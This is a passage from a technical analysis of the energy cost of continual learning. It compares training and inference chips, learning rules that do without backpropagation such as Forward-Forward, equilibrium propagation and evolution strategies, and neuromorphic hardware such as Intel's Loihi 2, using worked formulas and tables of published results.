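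Even a modest difference in rates of improvement adds up. Suppose the energy efficiency of learning improves by 40 per cent a year and that of inference by 50 per cent. After 6.8 years, an update would use a tenth of the energy it does today, and reading a note would use a sixteenth. The break-even point between them, 600 queries in the earlier example, would rise to 960. The customer whose agent learned from each day's work in a single pass would go from using 2.7 times the energy of inference alone to 3.7 times, which is further above the twofold limit.

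*AI+HW 2035* (2026) sets a target of 1,000 times better efficiency in ten years for both training and inference. Chips improving at 40 per cent a year would contribute a factor of about 29, leaving a factor of about 35 for algorithms and software. If training and inference both improved by 1,000 times, the ratio between their efficiencies would not change.

### Chips that separate training from running

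Google used to alternate, roughly, between TPUs suited to training and TPUs suited to inference, but it made one of each for the eighth generation. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains why the designs differ. Inference needs more memory traffic per operation, so the TPU 8i has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, compared with six in the training chip, the 8t. The 8i's network also keeps delays short by limiting a message's path to 7 links, compared with 16 in Google's earlier ring-like layout, which suits training better. A single chip for both jobs would have circuits that took up space and power but sat idle half the time.

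This is decent evidence that large companies expect training and inference to remain separate, because chip designs take years and Google had to commit to this one well in advance. The design isn't much of an obstacle to online learning, since a lab can still train on one fleet of chips and serve from the other. Vahdat also writes that each chip can do both, with some loss of efficiency.

Some chip makers have gone further and built a model into the circuitry. The start-up Taalas did this with Llama 3.1 8B in its HC1 chip. According to *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026), HC1 runs roughly ten times faster than GPUs on about a tenth of the power. The paper also describes a design that would put a model's weights into the chip's metal wiring. Its designers predict a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency. Fixing the weights saves energy because they never have to travel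 from memory and the chip doesn't need circuits to write them. The activations and each user's conversation history still have to move, which limits the savings.

Wright and colleagues propose removing that traffic too. In a physical foundation model, the material would do the whole computation. Their main example is a block of glass whose internal structure encodes the weights, so that light passing through it comes out as the model's answer. Companies would make new hardware about once a year, as often as they release new models. So far the proposal rests on rough calculations, and HC1 holds a model more than a hundred times smaller than the trillion-weight models the proposal is meant for.

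If fixed chips reached frontier size, online learning would compare much less favorably with inference alone. If a fixed chip cut the energy used for inference to a tenth while learning stayed on ordinary accelerators, the customer whose agent learns from each day's work would use nearly 18 times the energy of inference alone, up from 2.7 times. A laboratory that had bought a year's worth of such chips would also have little reason to ship new shared weights every day.

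Adapters offer a way round this. Wright and colleagues expect fixed hardware to work alongside programmable chips, and mention keeping a small fraction of the weights changeable. The frozen weights could be built into the circuitry, with each customer's adapter stored in ordinary memory. Training the adapter would still require sending an error signal backwards through the frozen weights. A chip wired only for the forward pass can't do that, so the provider would have to train the adapter on other hardware.

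The strongest evidence against a lasting split comes from Google's product descriptions. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8i as optimised for "inference and reinforcement learning" and the 8t as mainly for large-scale pre-training. This separates building a base model from everything done to it afterwards, including the kind of training Cursor does on its users' reactions. The page also lists continuous reinforcement learning among the jobs that suit TPUs.

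The label makes technical sense, because generating text, which is inference, used at least half of the energy in the earlier example of 32 attempts. A chip can therefore suit reinforcement learning without being especially good at updating weights, and a product page is weak evidence of what Google's engineers intended. Still, a provider that already runs inference and weight updates on one kind of chip could train during quiet hours on machines it already owns. A later inference chip with more support for 16-bit arithmetic, or with memory set aside for gradients, would be a clearer sign that its designers expected the weights to change.

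## Judging learning rules that do without backpropagation

A chip that can run only the forward pass could still train a model if the learning rule had no backward pass. Several such rules exist, some of them decades old, and the papers that propose them often claim large energy savings. These claims usually cover a single training step, but total energy also depends on how many steps the rule takes. Nearly all the evidence comes from models far smaller than those in everyday use.

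### What backpropagation demands of a chip

Each layer of a network multiplies the activations it receives by a table of weights, W, and then applies a simple function to each result. Backpropagation passes an error signal, δ, down through the layers. For layer l,

δ(l) = W(l+1)ᵀ δ(l+1) × slope(l)

ᵀ means the chip uses the table in reverse, from outputs to inputs. slope(l) is how steeply the layer's function rises at the values it received. The gradient of a weight is the error at its output times its input.

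With backpropagation, a chip has to keep each layer's input until that layer's error arrives. The bottom layer of a 60-layer model has to wait for the errors of the 59 layers above it, a delay called backward locking. The backward pass also needs the same weights as the forward pass. An accelerator meets this condition automatically, since both passes read the weights from the same memory. It's harder for the brain, whose connections mostly carry signals one way, and for some chips modelled on it, although some analog arrays do run backpropagation.

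On ordinary accelerators, a new rule can save only a limited amount of energy. The forward pass accounts for a third of the arithmetic in training, so a rule that eliminated everything else would cut the arithmetic threefold. Moving activations and gradients in and out of memory may double the energy of training, so eliminating that too would raise the limit to about sixfold. Most rules save far less because they still multiply an error by an input for every weight, which takes another third of the arithmetic.

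### When a cheaper step costs more

Forward-Forward, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, trains each layer separately to produce a high score for real data and a low score for corrupted data, where the score is the sum of the layer's squared activations. No error signal passes between layers, so the chip doesn't need to store activations for a backward pass or delay any layer's update.

Spyra and Dzwinel (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*, measured the energy an A100 GPU used in almost 1,000 training runs on small image-classification tasks. Forward-Forward used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation. A related method, Mono-Forward, did better. It adds a small matrix to each layer that turns the layer's activations into a guess at the right label, and it trains the layers one after another to improve those guesses. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000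 small pictures in ten classes, training a network of 14 million weights with Mono-Forward used 20 per cent less energy than with backpropagation for the same number of passes over the data.

Mono-Forward kept improving for much longer, though, and took about four times as many passes to reach its best accuracy. The energy of a whole training run, relative to backpropagation, is

k × r

where k is how many times as many steps the rule needs and r is the energy of one step relative to a backpropagation step. For Mono-Forward this is 4.0 × 0.80, or 3.2 times the energy. A rule that needs k times as many steps saves energy only if each step uses less than 1/k as much. At four times the steps, each would have to use under a quarter of the energy, and the forward pass alone takes a third of the arithmetic.

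Whether Mono-Forward saves energy depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Its long run on CIFAR-10 used more energy than backpropagation but ended 3.9 points more accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it matched backpropagation's accuracy in about the same number of passes and used 12.5 per cent less energy. But the networks were poorly suited to the task because they treated each picture as a list of numbers. Mono-Forward's best score on CIFAR-10 was 66.4 per cent, while Spyra and Dzwinel's small convolutional network (a design made for images) reached 85.6 per cent with backpropagation. The GPU was also busy only 11.5 per cent of the time during the backpropagation runs. Laboratories keep their chips much busier, and Spyra and Dzwinel expect the power saving to shrink on a busier device.

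Forward-Forward hasn't moved far beyond tasks of this size. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) puts Forward-Forward's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10 to 20 points below backpropagation's and reports no known success on a harder dataset. It estimates energy savings of 10 to 100 times for its own variant, which simplifies each activation to a random on or off. Savings that large would allow many extra steps, but they don't help if the model never gets good enough.

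### Feedback alignment

Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn even when its errors travel back through fixed random numbers instead of the forward weights. The forward weights gradually come into rough agreement with the random ones, which makes the error signal useful. Direct feedback alignment goes a step further and sends the error at the output, δ(L), straight to every layer through a fixed random table B:

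δ(l) = B(l) δ(L) × slope(l)

If a hidden unit feeds one output through a weight of 2 and the error at that output is 0.5, backpropagation gives the unit an error of 1.0, ignoring the slope of the activation function. If the random number that replaces the weight is 0.7, the unit gets an error of 0.35, and its weights move in the right direction by the wrong amount. If the random number is −0.7, they move in the wrong direction until the forward weight adapts. The rule removes the waiting and the need for matching weights, but the chip still has to store each layer's input until the forward pass finishes.

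Direct feedback alignment works badly in deep networks. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, tested it on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A small transformer reached 73.6 per cent accuracy with backpropagation and 0.7 per cent with direct feedback alignment. They then replaced each random table with a small network that learns to guess the label from the layer's activations, and passed the error back through that network. Accuracy rose to 66.3 per cent.

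That is a big improvement, but the transformer was divided into only three blocks, with ordinary backpropagation inside each one. Accuracy falls when a network is divided into more blocks. On CIFAR-100, a 32-layer network scored 68.0 per cent with backpropagation, 55.4 per cent with the new rule in four blocks and 50.5 per cent with the new rule in sixteen.

Lin and colleagues also report a backward pass 4.4 times as fast as backpropagation's on the 32-layer network. They assumed that all the layers run at once and timed only the slowest, so the figure measures elapsed time, not energy use. The small extra networks add computation. They would add more in language models, because the feedback has to cover every possible output, and a commercial model has about 100,000 possible tokens, compared with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

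### Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation treats a network as a physical system that settles into a stable state, where its "energy", E, is at a local minimum. E is a mathematical score, not physical energy measured in joules. In predictive coding, a model from neuroscience, E is half the sum of the squared differences between each layer's activations and the values predicted from the layer below. An ordinary forward pass makes all these differences zero.

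To learn, the system adds a weak pull towards the right answer and settles again. The pull is the cost C, which measures how wrong the output is, times a small number β. With F = E + βC,

gradient ≈ (1/β) × [∂F/∂W after the pull − ∂F/∂W before it]

In a network with a single weight of 2, an input of 1 and a target of 3, the output is 2. If C is half the squared distance from the target, the true gradient is 2 − 3 = −1. With β = 0.05 the output settles at 2.0476, a rise of 0.0476. Dividing this rise by β and reversing the sign gives a gradient estimate of −0.95, and a smaller β would bring it closer to −1. In a deep network the pull toward the target spreads down layer by layer, and each weight's update uses only the difference at its output and the activity at its input. Settling still carries errors down through the same weights, so the rule suits physical systems whose connections work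 in both directions.

*Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (E P and Srinivasan, September 2025) described earlier networks trained with equilibrium propagation as small and clearly less accurate than similar ones trained with backpropagation. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports results close to backpropagation's with 15 hidden layers on a reduced version of ImageNet. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, combined the two methods on the full ImageNet benchmark. The right class was missing from their 10-layer network's top five guesses for 13.23 per cent of images, compared with 12.20 per cent for backpropagation. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, missed 15.3 per cent.

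Training took 18 days on one A100, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation. A simpler variant took 10 days and had an error rate of 14.02 per cent. Kerjan and colleagues didn't measure energy use, but a chip that runs 12 times as long probably uses roughly 12 times as much energy. They expect better software to close part of the gap. Both networks went through the data 50 times, so k is 1 and r accounts for the whole penalty. Each update took two rounds of settling with ten iterations each, and a GPU has to calculate every iteration. A physical device that settled by itself could have a far lower r, whereas Mono-Forward would need four times as many passes on any device. Kerjan and colleagues warn that it's unclear whether predictive coding networks would run efficiently on such hardware, and the physical demonstrations of equilibrium propagation that they list are all very small.

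Most language models are transformers, and *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) states that nobody knows whether predictive coding can train standard transformers. Kerjan and colleagues have since published a workshop paper on training a modified transformer with equilibrium propagation.

### Perturbing the weights

Zeroth-order methods change the weights slightly at random and watch what happens to the loss. One common form is

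gradient estimate = z × [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] ÷ 2ε

where θ is the list of all the weights, z is a random list of +1s and −1s, and ε is a small number. Karpathy's example loss, L = a × b + a with a = 2 and b = 3, has gradients of 4 and 2. With z = (+1, +1) the formula gives (6, 6), and with z = (+1, −1) it gives (2, −2). The average of the two is (4, 2), which is exactly right.

The method needs two forward passes but no stored activations or reversed weights, so it runs on any chip that does inference. *GRZO* (2026) describes regenerating z from a random seed, which avoids storing a second list as long as the model. Two forward passes take four operations per weight, compared with six for backpropagation, so the method saves operations only if it needs fewer than 1.5 times as many steps as backpropagation.

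It usually needs far more perturbations, because each one yields a single number that mixes the effects of every weight. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) gives the expected squared error of the estimate, relative to the squared size of the true gradient, as (d − 1)/n for d weights and n perturbations. This is 1 in the two-weight example and about 125,000 for 8 million weights and 64 perturbations. If the model grows tenfold, keeping the error constant takes ten times as many perturbations, each on a model ten times the size, so the compute per step rises a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for backpropagation.

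Results from training language models from scratch this way fit the formula. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026) found that a purely zeroth-order run stalled early, while backpropagation with a standard optimizer converged on the same budget. Chaubard and colleagues got better results by splitting the model into parts that learn separately, which lowers d for each part. But their main comparison used 8.44 million weights, and a trillion-weight model is more than 100,000 times as large.

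Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, beat a backpropagation baseline on a small character-level model, with a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58. But the baseline used plain gradient descent, and the evolution strategies run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. A related method, the forward gradient, calculates the slope of the loss exactly along a few random directions. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) tested it on a GPT-2-style model and reached a perplexity of 386.7, where backpropagation reached 149.6 with the same tokens and number of updates. Perplexity is roughly how many equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Each step used 34.5 per cent less memory than backpropagation but took 3.2 times as long.

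Fine-tuning a finished model has gone much better. Evolution strategies make N copies of the model, add different random noise to each, and score every copy on the task. They then move the weights towards the noise that scored well:

θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is its score relative to the other copies, and α sets the step size. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used only 30 copies per step to teach models of up to 8 billion weights an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 8.1 to 61.2 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for the best of their reinforcement-learning runs. The usual explanation for why so few copies can work is that a trained model can learn a narrow task by changing its weights in only a few directions, so errors in the other directions do little harm to the score.

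Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO on four tasks, using a model of 4 billion weights. Evolution strategies were more accurate on three of the tasks after 100 rounds of updates and on all four after 300, but when the model learned the tasks one after another, the longer runs made it clearly worse at the earlier ones. To compare the methods at equal compute, Sarkar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with each method for the same time on one GPU. Evolution strategies scored 35 per cent on Countdown and GRPO scored 23. Memory probably explains much of the difference. The GPU could run 1,024 attempts at once with evolution strategies but only 64 with GRPO, partly because they chose a recurrent model, which needs little memory for each conversation. They also used evolution strategies to fine-tune a 14-billion-weight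 model on 32 GPUs, where GRPO wouldn't fit, and raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13 to 30 per cent. None of these studies measured energy use. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard evolution strategies often need substantial GPU time, and *Robust and Efficient Zeroth-Order LLM Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Bayesian Subspace Optimizer* (2026) allows its runs up to 20,000 steps because zeroth-order methods converge slowly.

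For a model that keeps learning, the errors in the unimportant directions could matter more than the compute. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on the four tasks in a row and measured how far its weights had moved from the start after each one. With evolution strategies the distances were 87, 123, 150 and 173, about 90 to 100 times GRPO's. They grew almost exactly with the square root of the number of tasks, as in a random walk. If that pattern held for a year of daily updates, each moving the weights as far as one of these tasks, the total drift would be about 19 times that of a single update. After the four tasks, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO. Evolution strategies did better than GRPO on a test of following instructions, so the drift didn't damage everything.

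Sarkar and colleagues store each copy's noise as a small adapter, so the copies can share one set of base weights and run at up to 91 per cent of the speed of plain inference. A provider could in principle answer each customer with a slightly different copy and learn from the reactions, using very little extra energy. But users' reactions are a much noisier signal than the output of a program that checks arithmetic, and every customer would talk to a model that nobody had tested.

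### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Furthest result by late 2026 | Against backpropagation | Compute or energy, relative to backpropagation | Energy measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward | CIFAR-10 | 10–20 points less accurate | 4.1–6.3 times the energy | Yes, on a GPU |
| Mono-Forward | CIFAR-100, 14 million weights | Equal with the same passes, 5 points better with about four times as many | 0.88 times the energy, then 3.8 times | Yes, on a GPU |
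| Feedback alignment, improved version | ImageNet, small transformer in three blocks | 66.3% against 73.6% | Less waiting, some extra work | No |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | ImageNet, 10 layers | 13.2% error against 12.2% | 12 times the time | No |
| Forward gradient, from scratch | GPT-2-style language model | Perplexity 387 against 150 | 3.2 times the time per step | No |
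| Evolution strategies, from scratch | Small character-level model | Slightly better than plain gradient descent | About 180 times the GPU-hours | No |
| Evolution strategies, fine-tuning | 14 billion weights, competition mathematics | Similar to GRPO on a 4-billion-weight model | More accurate than GRPO for the same GPU time on a 1.5-billion-weight model | No |

On ordinary accelerators, Mono-Forward is the only rule in the table with a measured energy saving at equal accuracy, and it saved only an eighth on a small task. None of these rules should bring forward the date for daily shared updates, which already cost a large provider little with backpropagation. They matter mainly for the question of new hardware. If a chip used a fiftieth of the energy per step, a rule that needed ten times as many steps would still use less energy overall. Some neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2,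 already run a local rule with one broadcast signal.

A forecaster should give little weight to another good result on small images. Much stronger evidence would be a local learning rule that trained a billion-weight language model from scratch and came within a few per cent of backpropagation's loss, with energy use measured for the whole system.

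## Judging neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips can run local learning rules in hardware, and researchers report much larger energy savings for them than for any rule on a GPU. In November 2025, *Real-time Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues) described a system that learned to recognise objects with 5,600 times less energy per example than the best alternative on a small GPU. Most of the team work at Intel, which makes the chip. In October 2026 they published a revised comparison in which the chip's figures were the same but the competing methods were programmed more efficiently, and the energy ratios now ranged from 70 to 403.

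Even a ratio of 70 is far above the tenfold saving in the new-hardware question. But the ratio covers only one step of a small task and leaves out most of the gap between that task and a frontier model.

### Where the savings come from

A neuromorphic chip is a grid of small processing cores, each with its own memory. Intel's Loihi 2 has 128 cores, and each holds up to 128 kilobytes of weights. A core simulates many artificial neurons. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives and sends out a spike when the total crosses a threshold. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (Yousefzadeh, 2025), a tutorial on building such chips, describes a spike as a small packet of data. The packet has to identify its sender because the neurons share wires, and on Loihi 2 it can also carry a number.

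The first saving comes from skipping multiplications by zero. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. An ordinary accelerator normally does all million multiplications, but a neuromorphic chip does 50,000 if only 5 per cent of the inputs spike. Yousefzadeh estimates that 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons are active at any moment.

The second saving comes from keeping weights next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Fetching a two-byte weight from an A100's main memory takes about 210 picojoules, far more than the arithmetic done with it. Hajizada and colleagues' measurements imply that Loihi 2 uses about 20 picojoules for each multiply-and-add, including the memory read. Loihi 2 therefore uses far less energy than a GPU that fetches a weight for a single use. If about a dozen users share each fetch, the GPU uses about as much energy as Loihi 2, and with more users it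 uses less.

This comparison is rough, since the chips use different number formats, but it explains where neuromorphic chips do well. They suit a camera or robot that handles one stream of mostly empty data. A data centre that serves hundreds of people from one copy of a model has already removed much of the waste they are designed to avoid. Yousefzadeh cites several studies in which well-programmed ordinary processors beat specialised ones, including neuromorphic chips. Neuromorphic chips also differ widely in energy use. The first Loihi used 372 microjoules to run a small network that SpiNNaker2, another digital neuromorphic chip, ran on 7.1 microjoules.

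### One learning step on Loihi 2

The system Hajizada and colleagues built is called CLP-SNN, short for Continually Learning Prototypes in a spiking neural network. It learns 40 categories of household and office objects from short video clips, one frame at a time, and never sees a frame twice. For each frame:

1. An ordinary image network with fixed weights, running on a conventional GPU, turns the frame into 1,280 numbers. The system scales the list so that its length, in the geometric sense, is 1. Each non-zero number (564 of them on average) enters Loihi 2 as a spike carrying that value.
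2. Up to 300 prototype neurons receive the spikes. Each one stores a remembered pattern in its 1,280 incoming weights. It multiplies every input by the matching weight and adds the results, which gives a similarity score, y. An identical pattern scores 1.
3. Every prototype's total then rises by the same amount at each time step. The most similar prototype reaches the threshold first and fires, and its spike resets all the others. The label attached to the winner is the system's answer.
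4. A small program on the host computer compares this answer with the correct label and sends back a feedback signal, r, which is +1 for right and −1 for wrong. If no prototype fires within 11 time steps, a novelty detector fires instead, and the next unused prototype takes the example.
5. After 20 time steps, the chip's learning engine changes the weights.

The rule for the change is

Δw = α × (r × x − |r| × y × w)

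where w is a weight, x is the input arriving at it, and α is the learning rate. It is called a three-factor rule because it combines the activity coming in (x), the activity of the receiving neuron (y) and the feedback signal (r). All three are available at the connection. For prototypes that didn't win, r is zero and nothing changes. The learning rate falls as a prototype collects correct answers, which protects established memories from being overwritten.

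For example, if a prototype has two weights, (1, 0), and the input is (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.8. With α = 0.1 and correct feedback, the first weight changes by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.8 × 1) = 0 and the second by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.8 × 0) = 0.06. The prototype becomes (1, 0.06), which points slightly more towards the input. The second term in the formula keeps the prototype's length close to 1, so the chip never has to collect all the weights in one place to rescale them.

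Loihi 2 ran only a simplified version of this rule. When a prototype takes its first example, its weights are zero and α and r are 1, so the formula reduces to Δw = x. The chip copies the example into the weights and then freezes them. If the prototype later gives a wrong answer, the chip stores the new example in another prototype. The full rule runs only in simulation because of limits in the current software.

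The chip therefore does something close to saving notes and looking up the nearest match later, although it stores the notes as weights. The chip needs about twice as many prototypes as the full rule. In simulations, the full rule was 1.5 to 6.2 points less accurate with eight-bit weights than with ordinary precision, because after a few updates most weight changes were smaller than one step of the eight-bit format.

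Hajizada and colleagues expect the energy savings to carry over to the full rule because, at each learning step, the engine goes through all 1,280 × 300 = 384,000 connections, even though it changes only the 1,280 belonging to one prototype. This accounts for about 60 per cent of the operations, so a smaller change to the same weights would use just as much energy. The engine can skip work when an input is silent, but only if the programmer sets it up that way, and it can't skip the prototypes it isn't updating.

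### How 5,600 became 70

The comparison device was Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a 15-watt board for robots and cameras that contains a GPU and an ordinary processor (CPU). The table shows how much more energy the Jetson used per example than Loihi 2. The accuracies are for runs with 25 clips per category, in which Loihi 2 reached about 90 per cent.

| Method on the Jetson | Energy relative to Loihi 2 | Accuracy (%) |
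|---|---|---|
| SLDA on the GPU, first version | 5,600 times | 96 |
| SLDA on the GPU, efficient version | 403 times | 96 |
| Replay on the GPU | 341 times | 92 |
| CLP on the GPU | 183 times | 93 |
| CLP on the CPU | 70 times | 93 |

The first headline used SLDA, a statistical method, as its baseline because it was the most accurate alternative. SLDA relies on the inverse of a 1,280-by-1,280 table of numbers. The original program recalculated this inverse from scratch for each example, which takes about 2 billion multiply-and-adds. Each example changes the table in a very simple way, so a formula published in 1950 can update the old inverse with about 3.4 million instead. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly with this formula. Most of the factor of 5,600 therefore came from the inefficient original program. Loihi 2 was also about six points less accurate than SLDA.

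The Replay baseline stores 800 old examples and trains on 50 of them alongside each new one. It comes closest to the chip in accuracy, so 341 is a fair figure for choosing between those two systems. But it combines the benefit of a method that needs no replay with the benefit of a chip that runs that method efficiently.

CLP is the same learning method without spikes, so the comparison with it comes closest to isolating the effect of the hardware. It gives 183 on the Jetson's GPU and 70 on its CPU. The revised paper's 70 is the more relevant figure, because anyone running CLP on a Jetson would use the CPU. CLP on the Jetson was also about three points more accurate than the chip, mostly because Hajizada and colleagues chose a looser matching threshold to keep the network on the chip small.

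Much of the remaining ratio comes from idle power. The Jetson's GPU used roughly 9 millijoules for each CLP step, but only 1.15 went to the computation itself (dynamic energy). The rest went to power the board draws even when idle. Comparing only dynamic energy lowers the ratios to about 88 for the GPU and 32 for the CPU.

The GPU was also underused, far more than a frontier laboratory would allow. Across the four methods in the revised comparison, the number of operations varied 97-fold, but the time per step on the GPU varied only 1.7-fold, because most of that time was spent starting and managing tiny jobs. CLP used about 13,000 picojoules of dynamic energy per multiply-and-add on the Jetson's GPU, compared with about 1.4 at an H100's peak efficiency.

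The energy and accuracy figures also come from networks of different sizes. Hajizada and colleagues measured energy with 300 prototypes, but an emulation of the chip needed about 1,300 to learn 25 clips per category. With that many, each step would take at least four times as many operations on Loihi 2, but the GPU would hardly slow down. The 300-prototype network fits the runs with one clip per category, in which the chip scored 55.4 per cent and CLP 57.0.

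### The feature extractor

All of these ratios leave out the image network that turns each frame into 1,280 numbers. They also leave out the traffic between the chip and its host, which checks the answers. With the image network included, learning accounts for between 5 and 52 per cent of the GPU pipeline's dynamic energy. The saving on the whole pipeline is

overall saving = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

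where f is learning's share of the energy and s is the saving on the learning step. If f is 0.05, even a free learning step makes the pipeline only 1.05 times as efficient. If f is 0.52 and s is 183, the pipeline improves 2.07-fold, and a free step would bring that to 2.08. Improving s from 183 to 5,600 is worth almost nothing.

The result would change if the image network also ran on the neuromorphic chip. Hajizada, Neumeier and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CLANE* with a system that learns to recognise human actions. Its event camera reports only the pixels whose brightness changes, so at least 80 per cent of the data is zeros. They first trained the image network on a GPU with backpropagation, using 38 kinds of action, and froze it. They then put it on a single Loihi 2 chip with a learning layer, which learned 12 new actions from ten examples of each.

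| System | Accuracy (%) | Time per clip (ms) | Energy per clip (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLANE on Loihi 2 | 70.4 | 4.79 | 3.78 |
| Frame-by-frame network on the Jetson | 73.0 | 80 | 427 |
| Whole-clip network on the Jetson | 74.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Loihi 2 used over 100 times less energy than a network that processes a clip one frame at a time. It used 1.9 times more than a network that processes the whole clip at once, which suits a GPU much better. The whole-clip network has to wait for the clip to end or keep recalculating over a sliding window, so the neuromorphic system may still be better for a robot reacting live, but not for analysing recorded video. Learning used 0.12 of CLANE's 3.78 millijoules, about 3 per cent, so nearly all the energy again went to running fixed weights.

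### Reinforcement learning on the chip

*All On-Board* (Nesbit, Michel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs both a learning agent and its simulated environment on Loihi 2, so no outside computer takes part in the loop. The agent learns CartPole, a classic exercise in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. It uses Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that stores an estimate of future reward for every combination of situation and action. With 72 situations and two actions, this takes 144 weights. After each move, the chip adjusts one weight towards the reward it received plus the best estimate for the next situation.

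At best, 36 per cent of the agents trained on the Loihi 2 chip solved the task, compared with 62 per cent on a laptop processor. Nesbit and colleagues attribute the gap to the chip's less precise arithmetic and lower-quality random numbers. They report an energy advantage of more than 1,000-fold, but this counts only dynamic energy, which was 1.32 microjoules per training step on Loihi 2 and 1,948 on the laptop. Total energy per step was 105 microjoules on Loihi 2 and 7,024 on the laptop, a 67-fold advantage.

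The gap arises because nearly all of the Loihi 2 board's power went to keeping it switched on. The board drew 1.80 watts, of which 1.56 went to the conventional processors beside the neuromorphic cores. CLP-SNN's 0.05 millijoules over 0.33 milliseconds is only 0.15 watts, so the energy figure probably leaves out these processors. If they also drew 1.56 watts in that test, CLP-SNN's energy advantage over CLP on the Jetson would fall from 183 times to about 16 for the GPU, and from 70 times to about 6 for the CPU, which is the most relevant comparison. This estimate draws on two boards with different chip revisions, and a commercial product might not need those processors.

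### From 384,000 weights to a trillion

CLP-SNN's learning layer has 384,000 connections that can change. A trillion-weight model has 2.6 million times as many. Intel's largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, supports 128 billion synapses, the neuromorphic term for connections, so eight of these systems would apparently hold a trillion. Each has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. China's Darwin Monkey is similar, with 100 billion synapses on 960 chips and a power draw of about 2,000 watts, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

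These synapse counts assume that each weight takes very few bits. Each Loihi 2 chip has at most about 17 megabytes of memory for synapses, so Intel's figure of 120 million synapses per chip leaves about one bit for each. With eight-bit weights, a chip holds at most about 17 million, and a trillion weights would need about 60,000 chips.

Learning needs even more memory because each changeable connection also stores working values for the learning engine. In CLP-SNN, 10,240 of these connections take up about half of a core's synapse memory. At that density, a full chip would hold about 2.7 million, and a trillion-weight model would need roughly 370,000 chips, or more than 320 Hala Points, with a maximum power of over 800 kilowatts. Ordinary training of the same model needs at least 114 H200s to hold its state. A newer chip could pack weights more tightly, and another network might not need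 the routing table that takes up part of the memory in CLP-SNN's cores, but the gap in chip count is more than a thousandfold.

Adapters would fit more easily, since the smallest one for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, close to the number of changeable weights one chip can hold. But CLP-SNN's rule couldn't train it. The rule's feedback signal goes to the prototype that gave the answer, which is in the last layer, and carries no information about how a weight twenty layers earlier contributed to the mistake. Other local rules try to solve that problem but have not done so at language-model scale. Nesbit and colleagues point out that researchers have run backpropagation entirely on the first Loihi, so the chips don't rule it out. On a large model, though, it would need the stored activations and backward traffic that local learning is meant to avoid.

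Intel's management seems to expect a long wait. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one.

### Language models on neuromorphic hardware

Several groups have run language models on neuromorphic chips. The results below are all for inference with fixed weights, though readers can easily mistake headlines about them for progress on learning.

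Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a model with 370 million weights for the chip. Its main weights take only three values (a number, its negative and zero), so the chip can replace multiplications with additions. They put one block of the model on one chip and estimated that the whole model would use about 0.4 joules per token generated, roughly half the energy that transformers of similar size use on a Jetson.

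*Neuromorphic spike-based large language model* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-weight model running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. It generated 161.8 tokens a second on 13.8 watts of dynamic power, or 0.09 joules per token, and was 19.8 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A800 GPU. The GPU's speed in that comparison works out at about 74 tokens a second, which suggests it was serving one conversation at a time.

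| System | Weights in the model | Joules per generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, estimated | 370 million | 0.41 |
| Jetson, one text at a time | 400 million | 0.72–1.2 |
| H100, one text at a time | 370 million | about 10 |
| FPGA, dynamic energy only | 1.5 billion | 0.09 |
| H100, 64 texts at a time | 8 billion | 0.10 |

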